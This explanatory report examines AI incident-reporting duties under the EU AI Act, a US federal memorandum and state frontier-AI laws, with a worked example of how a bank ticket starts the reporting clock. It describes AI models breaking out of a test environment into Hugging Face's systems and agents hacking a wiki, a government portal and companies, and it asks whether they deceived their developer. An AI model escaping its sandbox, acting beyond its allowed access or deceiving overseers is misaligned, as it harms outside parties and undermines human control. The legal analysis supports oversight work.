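Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that a voluntary code of practice suggests watching software repositories, public forums and social media for patterns of use. The Act doesn't mention near misses, but under the code a provider may have to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model after one, so companies that sign the code have to track more events than they have to report.

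The reporting threshold has produced inconsistent results. According to Hennis, who writes for a training company, OpenAI filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a German wiki, although the event had no obvious victim or damage of the kind the Act lists. The Commission did not say when it received the report or which article the report fell under. In the RubyGems case, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

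### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face intrusion?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI told the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to.

The first argument against a duty to report is that the intrusion doesn't meet the definition of a serious incident. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that it caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding.

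OpenAI could also rely on Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. The intrusion happened during an internal evaluation, and one of the two models involved was unreleased.

By contrast, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable, though they warn that future ones may not be. The Act's definition includes harm caused "directly or indirectly", so it isn't limited to immediate injuries. The Act doesn't specify how much damage counts as serious harm to property, or whether the cost of repairing a compromised computer system is included. An intrusion that exposed personal data on a large scale could also breach obligations that protect fundamental rights.

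The testing exclusion covers only activity "prior to" a model's release, so it may not protect tests of a model already on sale. It also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI had intended a closed test, but its models acted against a real company. The Act contains no rule for tests that were meant to be closed but affect the outside world.

Based on the public facts, the definition is more likely than the exclusion to rule out a reporting duty, because none of the four harms clearly occurred and the exclusion may not cover both models.

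*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) first reported that the European Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said such requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

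In December 2026, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent the requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources suggested the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could pursue that charge without deciding whether OpenAI owed an incident report, but it would still have to overcome the testing exclusion.

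### Rules in the United States

The White House budget office (OMB) set monitoring duties for federal agencies, but not for private banks, in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use and keep monitoring them afterwards, with periodic human review. They must monitor for harmful effects and for changes in the system, its data or its context. An agency that can't meet the memorandum's minimum practices must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

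Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report AI models that break out of test environments. Several large developers have signed a White House accord that commits them to controls and audits, but reporting duties come mainly from states and are recent. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

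California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. All three apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models.

| Rule | Trigger | Responsible party | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 72 (monitoring) | Supplying a high-risk system or putting it into use | Provider | Throughout the system's lifetime | No routine report; the plan is part of the technical documentation |
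| EU Article 73 (reporting) | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Provider | 2, 10 or 15 days at the latest | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems |
| EU Article 55 (reporting) | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Model provider | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| OMB M-25-21 (monitoring) | Use of high-impact AI | Federal agency | Throughout use | The agency's own officials |
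| California SB 53 (reporting) | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 (reporting) | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | 72 hours | State authorities |

The three states define a critical safety incident essentially the same way. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applied that definition to the Hugging Face intrusion. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation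 designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

It was unclear whether the models deceived OpenAI, because they may just have used every available means to finish the task. The incident arguably met the condition about evaluations, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and had not set out to provoke an attack on a real company. Catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet, because the financial damage was limited and no one was injured. Arnold and Llerena wrote within weeks of the intrusion, before METR published its investigation, so later evidence could change the answer on deception. In late November, though, Fischer and Presta still found that no breakout had clearly met the states' definition.

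### How a ticket can start the legal clock

Suppose the bank launches a credit-scoring tool in January 2028, after the Annex III rules begin. On 3 March, a rejected applicant complains, and staff open a severity 3 ticket. On 10 March, an analyst finds that the tool has wrongly rejected 400 people whose names are common in one region. A lawyer first reads the ticket on 20 March.

If the bank became aware of the incident on 3 March, its 15 days ended on 18 March, before the lawyer saw the ticket. If it became aware on 10 March, it has until 25 March. The second date is easier to defend, because the bank couldn't identify a serious incident from one complaint about a rejected loan. But 15 days is the maximum, and Article 73 requires an immediate report once a likely link to the tool is found. The analyst had already found one, so waiting ten days for legal review would be hard to justify on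 either date.

The ticket should therefore record when staff first received a signal, when someone recognised a possible serious incident and when the evidence pointed to the AI system. It should also name the person who decided whether to report and give their reasons. If the bank had bought the tool from a vendor, the vendor's reporting deadline might run from when the bank became aware of the incident. A bank that waited ten days to tell the vendor could then leave it only five days to report.

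The legal duty to report an incident depends on what kind of system was involved and what kind of harm resulted. An internal severity level measures how urgently staff must act, so it can't determine whether an incident is reportable.

| Event | Internal severity | Likely legal position in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant shows customers other people's account histories | 1 | Outside Article 73, but probably reportable within 72 hours under data-protection law |
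| The assistant pays wrongful refunds of $12,000 an hour | 2 | Outside Article 73; financial rules may apply |
| A safeguard blocks a fraudulent bulk refund | 2 | Outside Article 73, and nobody was harmed |
| The credit-scoring tool rejects applicants from one region, with one complaint so far | 3 | Possibly reportable under Article 73 |

The breach-notification duty in the first row matters most for the assistant. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to notify the data-protection authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The AI Act leaves that duty in place. The bank could send every ticket that involves personal data, possible discrimination, physical harm or a high-risk system to a lawyer the day it opens, whatever its severity.

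Legal duties also affect the repair. After reporting a serious incident, a provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. The bank's engineers should therefore save the faulty version, its settings and the relevant traces before they start experimenting. They can stop the tool from rejecting more applicants in the meantime.

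### How much companies should have to report

Arnold and Llerena argue that current state laws require reports too late and in too little detail. A company may have to establish deception and increased catastrophic risk before it knows whether it must report, even though reports are meant to help answer such questions. They would instead require companies to report whatever would most improve the government's understanding of risk, such as unexpected behaviour, dangerous new capabilities and security failures. They would also cover models that companies use only internally, because these are often more capable than public ones and may have fewer safeguards.

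When disclosure is voluntary, the company decides when to report. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. Google took nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies, and did so only after a newspaper asked about it.

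The objections concern burden, liability and confidentiality. Law firm Latham & Watkins calls the Commission's draft template for high-risk systems extensive and warns that the deadlines are short. Reporting too much could also overwhelm the authorities. If the bank had to report every attempted unauthorised action, it would send 60 reports a day, 57 of them about attempts its controls had blocked. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events, and a brief initial notice where a full report would interfere with the response. This seems a reasonable answer to the objection about burden.

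Liability is harder to deal with. Latham & Watkins notes that companies could face fines for failing to report and civil claims from affected users, so a company may fear legal consequences whether or not it reports. The code of practice states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, but someone could still use the reported facts in a lawsuit. Rules that apply only after a company discovers a problem can also discourage it from looking. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum standards for risk assessment so that a company can't avoid reporting by testing less.

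Reports may also contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. Arnold and Llerena want clear confidentiality rules, and would let companies combine and anonymise some reports. Anonymity would offer little protection, because so few companies build frontier models that officials could often guess which one had filed a report. But Arnold and Llerena also criticise state laws that restrict sharing what companies disclose about their internal use of models, because the federal agencies best placed to respond to a national security threat might never see this information.
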